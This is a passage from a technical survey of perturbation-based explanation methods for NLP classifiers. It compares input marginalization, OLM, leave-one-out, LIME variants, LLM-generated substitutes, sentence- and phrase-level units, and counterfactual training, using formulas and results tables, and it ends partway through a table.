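Two teams published nearly the same method in 2020. Harbecke and Alt call theirs OLM, for occlusion and language modeling, and Kim and colleagues call theirs input marginalization. Both score the token in position $i$ as follows:

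1. Put BERT's mask token in position $i$ and have BERT estimate how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to appear there.
2. Choose the substitutes. Kim and colleagues keep every entry with a likelihood above 0.00001. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 at random, so likely words come up more often.
3. Insert each substitute into the text and run the classifier on the result.
4. Average the outputs, with each substitute weighted by its likelihood. (Random draws already have the right proportions, so OLM can take a plain average.)
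5. Subtract this average from the output on the original text.

With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without token $i$ and $w$ for a substitute, the score is

$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w).$$

This is leave-one-out with the conditional value function. OLM's scores are differences in probability, so they lie between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues convert both terms to log odds before subtracting, so their scores can be much larger. Both methods count the original word as one of the substitutes, which is important.

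The main cost is running the classifier. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so trying all of them in a 20-token text would take about 610,000 runs. Kim and colleagues tested how far they could shorten the list without changing the scores:

| Substitutes kept | Average number per position | Correlation with the scores from the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
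| Likelihood above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Likelihood above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Likelihood above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 |

A likelihood cut-off works better than a fixed number of substitutes because some gaps have only a few plausible substitutes and others have hundreds. A cut-off of 0.001 keeps 33 substitutes on average but matches the full scores better than using the 100 most likely substitutes. The cut-off Kim and colleagues chose still requires about 15,800 runs for a 20-token text, compared with 21 for plain leave-one-out and 5,000 for LIME's default settings.

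OLM needs at most 2,000 runs for the same text, but its random draws add noise. The standard error of an average of 100 outputs between 0 and 1 can be as high as 0.05, so small OLM scores may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also extended the method to score two tokens together. BERT first proposes a word for one gap while both are masked, and then a word for the other gap with the first one filled in:

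$$p(w_i, w_j \mid x_{\setminus i,j}) = p(w_j \mid x_{\setminus i,j})\; p(w_i \mid x_{\setminus i}, w_j).$$

With 791 candidates per gap, a single pair of tokens has about 626,000 combinations. Longer phrases would need random sampling or a much stricter cut-off.

### What the original papers found

Harbecke and Alt were worried about classifiers that treat broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. For these classifiers, deleting almost any word from a positive review lowers the output, while deleting words from a negative review changes little. The scores then depend on how the classifier responds to broken grammar rather than on the opinion each word conveys about the film.

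OLM was compared with other methods on RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks. The average correlation between OLM's scores and those from deleting words was 0.60 on MNLI's sentence pairs, 0.52 on SST-2's film reviews and 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

The low correlation for CoLA makes sense. Deleting "sing" from "They can sing." may turn a good sentence into a bad one, while BERT's substitutes will usually keep it grammatical, so deletion would give "sing" a high score and OLM a low one. But a low correlation only shows that the two methods disagree, and some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. Harbecke and Alt do not claim to have shown that OLM's scores are more accurate, and they point out that there is no general way to evaluate explanations. Harbecke argues this point at greater length in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers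 with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021).

In the film review that begins with "forced", for example, deletion gives that word a low score because the rest of the review is negative enough without it, while OLM gives it a high score because many of BERT's substitutes make the classifier switch to positive. OLM's score therefore measures how "forced" compares with the words that might have been there, including some that praise the film.

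Harbecke and Alt also propose OLM-S, the standard deviation of the outputs over the substitutes. It measures how much the choice of word in a position could matter, regardless of which word is there. Its highest value in this review is 0.47, close to 0.5, the largest standard deviation a probability can have.

Kim and colleagues tried to show that their scores were better. They replaced the highest-scored words in 700 film reviews with words proposed by BERT, up to 20% of each review, and plotted the classifier's confidence as they replaced more words. The average area under this curve, where lower is better, was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for zero erasure. They did not include plain deletion in the comparison. The differences are small, and the test favours input marginalization because both replace words with BERT's suggestions.

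Another test measured the share of words people had rated positive that were among the ten highest-scored tokens in a positive review. The share was 72% for input marginalization and 64% for zero erasure. Random scores would get roughly 50%, because ten tokens is about half of a typical SST-2 sentence.

They also tried different sources of substitutes. Drawing words uniformly from the vocabulary gave poor explanations, and drawing them according to their overall frequency, as the marginal value function does, was only slightly better. BERT did better, although it gave fairly high scores to "film" and "movie", which indicate little about sentiment. After they fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

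Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that a better language model gives better explanations. But a language model trained on film reviews is also more likely to predict "film" when the word is missing, which would lower the score even for a classifier that relied heavily on the word.

### A second look at leave-one-out

Pham and colleagues repeated these experiments with plain deletion as a competitor and with tests that favour neither method. One of them was ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the highest-scored tokens from every text, trains new classifiers on what is left and measures their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the more useful the removed tokens were. These are the average accuracies of five classifiers on SST-2, compared with 92.62% on intact texts:

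| Tokens removed | Leave-one-out with deletion | Input marginalization | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% |
| 20% | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% |
| 30% | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% |

Both methods find words that matter, but neither is clearly better. The same was true when BERT filled the gaps with replacement words. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, and it favoured deletion at 10%. Six independent comparisons of equally good methods would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time, so the results are best treated as a tie.

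Pham and colleagues then used the F1 score to compare the explanations with words that people had marked as important. The score combines precision (the share of highlighted words that people had marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the method highlighted).

| Dataset | F1, leave-one-out with deletion | F1, input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.534 | 0.519 |
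| e-SNLI, words marked by at least two people | 0.544 | 0.524 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by three people | 0.521 | 0.457 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.232 | 0.093 |

Deletion scored higher than input marginalization on all three datasets, though on SST only because of its higher recall. Input marginalization had better precision there (0.513 compared with 0.476). The large gap on MultiRC is less informative because people marked whole sentences in that dataset, so every "the" and "of" in a relevant sentence counts as important. Input marginalization highlighted only 6% of the tokens, compared with 27% for deletion, which makes it hard for that method to score well.

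The last test replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random ones. Explanations should then change a lot, because the classifier's decisions no longer reflect what it learned. On SST-2, 71% of the scores from deletion changed sign, compared with 62% of those from input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%. The scores from deletion also changed more in size, but on the film reviews in SST-2 they were larger to begin with.

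To save time, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely words for each gap. The resulting scores had an average correlation of just 0.72 with those from the full method, so the full method might do somewhat better or worse. But it would have to do much better to justify needing hundreds of times as many runs as deletion.

### Why predictable words get low scores

Pham and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of improvement. Deleting a single word does little damage, so there is little to repair, and BERT often puts the original word back.

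Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.95 with a certain word and 0.05 with any other word in its place. The word decides the outcome, so we would expect a score of about 0.90. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.98, the average output is

$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932,$$

and the score is only 0.95 − 0.932 = 0.018. More generally, if $p$ is the likelihood of the original word and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the average output over all other substitutes,

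$$a_i = (1 - p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big).$$

The first factor is how hard the word is to guess, and the second is how much the classifier depends on it. At a likelihood of 0.5, the same word would get a score of 0.45.

Likelihoods as high as 0.98 are not unusual. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, and BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 and "stone" 0.976. When BERT ranked the original word first, it gave that word an average likelihood of between 0.81 and 0.86. At 0.81, the word's score must be between -0.19 and 0.19, whatever the classifier predicts.

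That limit applies to differences in probability, and it is looser for the log odds that Kim and colleagues use. In the example above, the score in log odds is 0.47, while a word that BERT never predicted would get 8.5. If the classifier's original output were 0.9996, the scores would be 5.6 and 15.5. Log odds magnify small changes in probability near 0 and 1, so a predictable word can still get a substantial score when the classifier is very confident.

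We could also leave the original word out of the average, which means dividing the score by $1 - p$. In the example, this gives 0.018/0.02 = 0.90, as we wanted. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining substitutes are then too unlikely to produce natural text. After "stepping", BERT's next choices for the film review are "rolling", with a likelihood of 0.005, and "casting", with 0.002. Neither makes sense in "a good rolling stone for director Sprecher". The correction works well for a word with a likelihood of 0.5, where plenty of good substitutes remain, but it is less necessary there because including the original word only halves the score.

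### Is a low score for a redundant word a mistake?

A defender of input marginalization could answer that the score is supposed to be low. Harbecke and Alt describe the score as the value of the information a word adds, and a word adds almost none if the rest of the text already implies it.

This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't make the scores a good guide to which words matter. In the e-SNLI pair about hot air balloons and cars, BERT gives "hot", "air" and "balloons" likelihoods of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, so all three get scores near zero. Each score is right for its own word, since any one of the three could be removed without losing meaning. But someone who sees three low scores will conclude that the whole phrase doesn't matter, although it is half of the contradiction.

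The scores of these words also stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier. The scores therefore reflect the fact that "hot air balloons" is a common phrase in English, which we could have learned without the classifier.

The problem is less serious for some of the words that people marked as important, because these are often harder to guess. BERT's first choice was correct for 41% of the marked words in SST, compared with 49% of all words. In e-SNLI, the figures were 43% and 59%. But in MultiRC, the marked words were slightly easier to guess than the rest.

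Reporting the original word's likelihood alongside its score would resolve much of the ambiguity. Shilpika and colleagues use a measure of spread in a similar way.

### Replacing many words at once

LIME's samples lack about half their words, so substitutes have much more damage to repair there. Pham and colleagues tested this by having BERT fill every gap in LIME's samples with its likeliest word. Averaging over several substitutes would have been too slow. They used 1,000 samples per text and evaluated the explanations with three versions of ROAR. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 after retraining, and lower is again better:

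| How ROAR removed the words | What LIME did with missing words | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Deleted them | 75.51% | 75.30% | 77.45% |
| Deletion | Replaced them using BERT | 73.99% | 72.22% | 70.82% |
| Replacement by BERT | Deleted them | 78.14% | 73.44% | 70.57% |
| Replacement by BERT | Replaced them using BERT | 74.13% | 70.44% | 70.48% |
| Replacement by BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | Deleted them | 78.83% | 74.47% | 72.18% |
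| Replacement by BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | Replaced them using BERT | 75.78% | 71.33% | 68.76% |

The version with BERT did better in all nine comparisons, usually by about 3 points. It also did better when ROAR deleted the words, so its advantage doesn't depend on a test that uses BERT.

But the improved LIME didn't beat leave-one-out, the simplest method. When ROAR deleted the top 20% or 30% of words, accuracy fell further with leave-one-out (to 68.94% and 67.89%), which needs about 20 runs of the classifier rather than 1,000. For short film reviews, choosing a method that deletes fewer words at a time may therefore help more than replacing deleted words with a language model's suggestions.

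Replacement also didn't bring LIME closer to human judgement. Its F1 score on SST was 0.568 with deletion and 0.557 with BERT, and fine-tuning BERT on film reviews made no difference. Human highlights don't show which words a classifier uses, so this result doesn't disprove the gains under ROAR, but it leaves the evidence for replacement limited to one kind of test on one dataset.

LIME can also pull the scores of predictable words towards zero, because its linear model treats a word as missing even when BERT has restored it. BERT should restore the original word less often than in leave-one-out, because it has only half the text to predict from.

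### Generating whole texts

Some methods drop the idea of filling gaps and generate entire texts that resemble the original. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, introduced one such method, and Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, developed it into a method called XPROA. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that converts a text into a short list of numbers and converts such lists back into text. XPROA works as follows:

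1. Train the autoencoder on 200,000 reviews.
2. Find the 20 real reviews that are closest to the original text among those the classifier assigns to the other class.
3. Take points between pairs of these reviews, and then points between the results and the original text. Convert the points back into new texts.
4. Repeat this with the closest new texts from the other class.
5. Keep up to 400 of the closest texts, half from each class, and fit a weighted linear model to the words they contain.

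The new texts contain words that the original does not, so XPROA can score those words as well. For the restaurant review "the desserts were very bland," it gave high scores to "sausage" and "rooms". Cai and colleagues found that both words were rare in the training data and appeared mostly in negative reviews, so the classifier had learned to treat them as negative. LIME couldn't have found this fault from the same review because it only tests words already in it.

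The comparison with LIME is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues edited each text according to its explanation and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For a neural network trained on restaurant reviews, it fell by 0.827 with XPROA and 0.506 with LIME. But the LIME edits could only mask or repeat existing words, while the XPROA edits could also insert new ones. Inserting "good" into a complaint about a dessert can easily change the prediction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to insert words gave their methods an advantage.

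They also offer an alternative, XPROB, that doesn't need a neural generator. It starts from real reviews of the other class and gradually inserts words from the original text wherever the neighbouring words make them likely. This often produces ungrammatical text, such as "were the very bland: desserts". Yet XPROB did about as well as XPROA in most of the tests. Much of the improvement over LIME may therefore come from including texts near the classifier's decision boundary, rather than from making the texts read naturally.

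A test of stability supports the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues put 200 pairs of adjectives and nouns into five similar sentences each, such as "The pizza is horrible", and measured how much the adjective's score varied between sentences. XPROA, the method with the most natural texts, was the least stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.148, compared with 0.109 for LIME and 0.082 for XPROB.

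XPROA's explanations also depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder, so a user would have to trust one opaque model to explain another. XPROA took 4 to 17 seconds per explanation, while LIME took about a tenth of a second or less. The reviews averaged fewer than nine words, and longer texts would be harder to generate.

### Large language models as the source of substitutes

Large language models write much more fluently than these autoencoders and can follow instructions about what to change. LLiMe, a method from 2025, uses a large language model to paraphrase the whole text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and tone all at once, so it is unclear which change affected the classifier.

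Their own method goes back to filling gaps. It first selects which words to mask, then has Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace them and leave the others unchanged. Each explanation uses only 20 samples. In half of them, Claude chooses words meant to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half, words meant to change it. For the samples meant to change the label, the masks favour words that already seem important, such as "terrible", and the instructions forbid Claude to replace these with synonyms.

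Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts by comparing its scores with words that people had marked. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scoring would give an area of 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (hate speech) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
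| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, but LIME's scores are suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues attribute them to broken text that gives no useful signal, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it ranked the words roughly in reverse. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM.

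Explaining the wrong class could produce this pattern. All the CoLA texts were ungrammatical and all the HateXplain texts were hateful or offensive, so scores for the opposite class would be reversed throughout. In SST-2, where the classes were balanced, the reversed and correct rankings would average about 0.5. This is only a guess, but it makes the comparison with SHAP more trustworthy than the one with LIME, because SHAP also removes words and never fell below 0.5.

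LIME-LLM's advantage over SHAP is also less consistent than it appears in the table. On SST-2, SHAP scored higher, 0.455 to 0.425, on a second measure that gives more weight to precision. LIME-LLM's scores also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, its SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578, and with Gemini 3 Flash, its CoLA score was 0.544, the same as SHAP's. With 50 texts per dataset, some of these differences could be due to chance.

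Using an instructed model creates practical problems too. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LIME-LLM avoids LLiMe's repeated requests by asking for all 20 samples at once, but it still took about 23 seconds per text. That might be fast enough for investigating a few decisions, but not for explaining every post on a large platform.

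The biggest uncertainty is whether the scores reflect the classifier or Claude. Claude has learned which words people associate with sentiment or hate speech, and LIME-LLM prompts it to use those associations to change the label. If most of the label-changing samples mask "terrible" and most of the others keep it, "terrible" will get a high score even when a different replacement in the same sample changed the prediction. Agreement with human highlights could then come partly from Claude. A simple check would be to randomize the classifier's weights, as Pham and colleagues did. If LIME-LLM still highlighted the words people expect, those highlights would be coming from Claude.

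## Does perturbing phrases or sentences instead of words help?

Removing dependent words together avoids some broken text without guessing a replacement. If "San Francisco" is a single unit, a mask either keeps or removes the whole name, so "San York" never appears. In the two-text language, the score of the phrase is the output with it minus the average output without it, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The classifier's outputs on the impossible phrases, $a$ and $b$, no longer affect the score. But the score doesn't show how much of the 0.5 is due to "San".

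Experiments show that perturbing phrases or sentences instead of words makes the altered texts less unusual to most language models. It is harder to tell whether this improves the explanations, because most comparisons changed several things at once.

### From words to phrases to sentences

Take the passage "Our flight left San Francisco late. The crew served hot coffee. We landed in New York at midnight." It has 18 different words. We can divide it into 11 phrases, five of which are single words such as "left". The other six are "Our flight", "San Francisco", "The crew", "hot coffee", "in New York" and "at midnight". The averages below assume that LIME draws its masks in the usual way:

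| Unit | Number of units | Possible masks | Phrases split per sample (out of 6) | Sentences partly deleted per sample (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 18 | 262,144 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Phrase | 11 | 2,048 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Sentence | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With words as units, 89% of the samples split at least one phrase. Masking whole phrases prevents this but still leaves most sentences incomplete. Deleting only "landed", for example, leaves "We in New York at midnight." Masking whole sentences avoids both problems, but the explanation then has only three scores.

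Perturbing sentences also helps because there are fewer possible masks to sample. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, calculated that an average paragraph in SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, has 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences. That gives about $2.8 \times 10^{41}$ possible masks for words and 34 for sentences. Twenty runs of the model would cover 58% of the sentence masks and almost none of the word masks.

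### Ways of forming units

Sentences are the easiest units to find. GUTEK, Rychener and colleagues' method, splits a text into sentences and creates the altered copies that are missing the fewest sentences. Like LIME, it then fits a linear model to the copies, but it doesn't weight them.

Smaller units can come from grammar. Shi and colleagues proposed keeping or removing words together if they depend on one another. They find these words with Stanford CoreNLP, a language-analysis toolkit.

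Another option is to keep words as the units but restrict which subsets the method tests. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, does this. We add whole groups to an empty text in random order, and when we reach the group that contains word $i$, we add its words one at a time. The score is the average change when word $i$ arrives. If there are $m$ groups, and word $i$ belongs to group $G$ with $g$ words, this is

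$$\phi_i = \sum_{R}\ \sum_{T \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\big],$$

where $R$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_R$ contains all the words in those groups. Only the group that contains word $i$ can be incomplete. With the 11 phrases above as groups, the calculation uses 18,432 of the 262,144 possible texts, and none of them has more than one split phrase.

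The groups can also contain smaller groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives an image example in which 50 features have about $10^{15}$ subsets, but a three-level hierarchy reduces the number of evaluations needed to 4,096. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) applies the Owen value to text, and *SCAR* (2025) uses a heuristic parser to build the hierarchy.

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, works on a hierarchy of text spans. According to *ShapBPT* (2026), the underlying approximation tests only subsets that keep groups in other branches of the hierarchy whole. But the spans don't have to match grammatical phrases. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that such methods start from a flat sequence of tokens.

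MExGen perturbs paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, it starts from a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it modifies or completes. It treats a branch of the tree as a phrase if the branch has at most ten tokens, and divides longer branches again. It then merges some of the fragments, such as "to" with "the store".

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lets users choose whether to score tokens, sentences or concepts. The method assumes that someone has already identified these units. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and each symptom was one unit. Removing a symptom from the list leaves the prompt grammatical. But symptoms also depend on one another, so an arbitrary subset may describe a patient whom doctors rarely see.

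Using few units also makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values. Ten symptoms have 1,024 subsets, so the calculation takes 1,024 prompts if the software stores each answer for reuse. Naudot and colleagues also tested a version that removes symptoms only within a sliding window of three neighbours. It needs at most 64 prompts and never removes more than three symptoms at once, but its scores no longer add up to the total change in the output.

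### Do texts with whole sentences missing look more normal?

Rychener and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used BERT to compute embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text. They did the same after removing a random sentence from each passage, and again after removing the same number of random words. They then measured how far each set of altered texts had moved from the originals with the Wasserstein distance:

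$$W_1(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert x - y\rVert\big].$$

Here $\pi$ matches the points of one distribution with those of the other, and the distance is the smallest average gap that any matching can give. The distance was 8.6 for texts with words removed and 4.1 for texts with a sentence removed. Both kinds of text were missing the same number of words, so the difference must come from which words were missing.

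In the second test, they trained a random forest to tell altered texts from originals by their embeddings. The altered texts lacked either five words or one sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell gives the accuracy for missing words, followed by the accuracy for a missing sentence:

| Source of the embeddings | Wikipedia | Amazon reviews | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
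| BERT | 81% / 57% | 81% / 59% | 81% / 59% | 79% / 59% |
| DistilBERT | 79% / 56% | 79% / 56% | 78% / 57% | 78% / 56% |
| RoBERTa | 86% / 70% | 87% / 76% | 87% / 76% | 86% / 76% |
| ELECTRA | 92% / 60% | 92% / 60% | 91% / 61% | 92% / 60% |

A missing sentence was much harder to detect than five missing words, even though an average sentence in the Wikipedia texts has about 27 words. The test also understates how easy LIME's word removal is to detect, because LIME would remove about 69 words from a passage of that length.

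The exception is RoBERTa, whose embeddings revealed a missing sentence 70% to 76% of the time, almost as often as BERT's revealed five missing words. Rychener and colleagues do not explain this. They note that RoBERTa was not pretrained to predict whether one sentence follows another, but neither was ELECTRA, and ELECTRA's results were close to BERT's. The benefit of perturbing sentences instead of words may therefore depend on the model.

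Even for the other models, accuracies of 56% to 61% don't fully support the claim by Rychener and colleagues that texts with a missing sentence remain in-distribution. But a detectable change in an embedding doesn't prove that a classifier would handle the text badly. A more direct test would check whether classifiers give sensible outputs on both kinds of altered text.

### Are the explanations more accurate?

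To test accuracy, Rychener and colleagues used QUACKIE, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a paragraph answers a question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer. LIME scores words, so they added up its word scores within each sentence. The table shows the overlap between the sentences each method picked and the correct ones, for SQuAD paragraphs and two types of model:

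| Method | Samples per text | Classification model | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Saliency (uses gradients and removes nothing) | – | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| Random | – | 24.6% | 25.4% |

GUTEK was far better than LIME, and on a subset of the texts it was still better when LIME had 1,000 samples. But the benchmark task is to identify a sentence, which suits a method that scores sentences. LIME also had to estimate over a hundred word scores from the same ten samples that GUTEK used for about five sentence scores. In addition, GUTEK removes as little text as possible, while LIME removes about half. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the question-answering column shows that a method that removes no text can do just as well.

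The evidence for grouping dependent words has a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues explained a Chinese sentiment classifier's predictions on 1,000 texts. Their approximation had a smaller error than LIME's on 95% of the texts and explained more of the variation in the outputs on 98.4%. But they had also replaced LIME's linear model with a nonlinear one, which would usually fit better on any set of samples. For the Chinese texts, they used a word segmenter, which groups characters into words, so the experiment may not have tested groups of words.

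Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran a larger evaluation, with 500 to 1,000 texts for each combination of dataset and model. The models they tested write summaries or answer questions, so they output text rather than a class probability. To score an altered input, MExGen can use the average log probability of the original output given that input. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original.

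The evaluation deleted the highest-ranked parts of each input until 20% of its tokens were gone, and measured how much the output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. The three middle columns are MExGen with different scoring methods. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at once, and L-SHAP estimates Shapley values using only nearby units.

| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
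|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
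| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP could run the model at least as many times. The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where MExGen was still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP caught up because it tests larger removals.

Better units can explain only part of these results. In one test, ordinary LIME received the same units and the same number of runs as C-LIME, and C-LIME was clearly better. Limiting how much text is removed at once therefore helps even when the units stay the same. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that leave-one-out can beat LIME on short reviews. The evaluation did not compare C-LIME using words with C-LIME using phrases, which would have tested the effect of the units directly.

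Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having BERT fill the gaps and found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty.

### What larger units can hide

A score for a larger unit gives less detail about what the model responded to. In "The plot is dull, but the acting is wonderful", the two halves could cancel out and give the sentence a score near zero, even if the classifier responds strongly to both. But sometimes a longer unit is more informative. For one negative film review, LIME highlighted "worst", while GUTEK highlighted the sentence, which showed that the reviewer meant the worst villain rather than the worst screenplay. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, and 56.2% preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases to sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

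The units also come from analyzing the text before anyone has examined the model. A parser may put "not" and "good" in different phrases even if the model always processes them together. Leaving some units unscored can also hide the model's faults. MExGen's experiments excluded punctuation, so they couldn't have revealed a model's reliance on exclamation marks.

Removing a whole sentence can still leave a later pronoun with nobody to refer to, as removing "brother" did in an earlier example. It can also remove a step in an argument. In "The thief drove a red car. Tom's car is blue. The police therefore released him", removing the second sentence leaves no reason for the release. Rychener and colleagues suggest perturbing paragraphs when sentences depend heavily on each other, and words in short texts such as tweets.

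### Dividing the credit inside a unit

Someone who needs word scores still has to divide each unit's score among its words. PartitionSHAP gives every token in an undivided span the same score. For "San Francisco", this would mean 0.25 for each word, which happens to match the conditional Shapley values. But the equal split is a convention that doesn't measure each word's effect, and it would also give "absolutely" and "wonderful" equal credit in "absolutely wonderful".

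MExGen instead explains the most important units again in smaller pieces. It first scores the sentences and rescales the scores $\xi_s$ to run from −1 to 1:

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1.$$

It then divides the sentences whose scores are above a threshold and among the $k$ highest into phrases or words, and keeps the other sentences whole in the second round. The limit $k$ was three sentences for DistilBART. For the larger models, it was a quarter of the sentences when summarising and one sentence when answering questions.

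This saves a lot of computation, but Rychener and colleagues point out that searching for important words inside important sentences would bring back the unfamiliar inputs. For example, if the second round splits "San Francisco" into words, each word's score again depends on phrases that nobody writes. The problem is smaller than in ordinary LIME because MExGen removes only a few units at a time, so most of the text stays intact.

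The second round can also miss important words. With the larger models, MExGen used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to divide. If two sentences both state the answer to a question, removing either one alone changes the output little, so both could get low scores and not be divided.

A different approach is to report how words work together, rather than force their joint effect into separate scores. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, argue that ordinary attribution scores hide whether a word matters by itself or through its neighbours. For two words, the interaction is

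$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

In the earlier "not good" example, this is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. We can split the phrase's total effect of −0.4 into +0.4 for "good" alone, −0.1 for "not" alone and −0.7 for the combination. This split is much clearer than a Shapley value of 0.05 for "good".

But the interaction still requires the model's output on each word without the other. For "San Francisco", the interaction is $0.5 - 0.5(a+b)$, so it depends on the impossible phrases just as the word scores do. Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on small networks that had learned artificial languages perfectly, so the networks' rules were known. Some methods recovered the rules, but only with particular settings, and success on these languages did not reliably predict how well a method worked on English.

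## Can the model be trained or corrected to handle missing words?

Plausible replacements and larger units make the altered texts more natural. We can also keep the unnatural texts and change how the model handles them, either by training it on masked texts or by correcting its outputs afterwards. Training makes models much more accurate on masked texts with little downside, but it can change which words they rely on. Correcting the outputs doesn't change the model, but there is little evidence yet that it improves explanations of text models.

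### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training texts with their labels.
2. For each text, decide at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and then choose at random which ones to keep.
3. Remove the other tokens and add the masked copy to the batch with the original label. This doubles the size of the batch.
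4. Update the model on the whole batch in the usual way.

The masks are random because running LIME or a similar method on every text during training would be far too slow.

Hase and colleagues tested counterfactual training by training BERT on SNLI's sentence pairs with four removal operators. They did not test replacing words with substitutes because it would have taken too long. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. The only significant difference left was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were missing.

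These gains come from one model and one dataset, and each prediction was a majority vote over ten masked copies. An explanation uses the output on each copy separately, so the gain for explanations could be different. The results also don't show whether a model trained with mask tokens would handle deleted words, so it is safest to remove words the same way in training and in explaining.

The cost in ordinary accuracy was small. The supplement to their paper gives these figures for intact texts, using the best of ten training runs:

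| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.84% | 85.08% |
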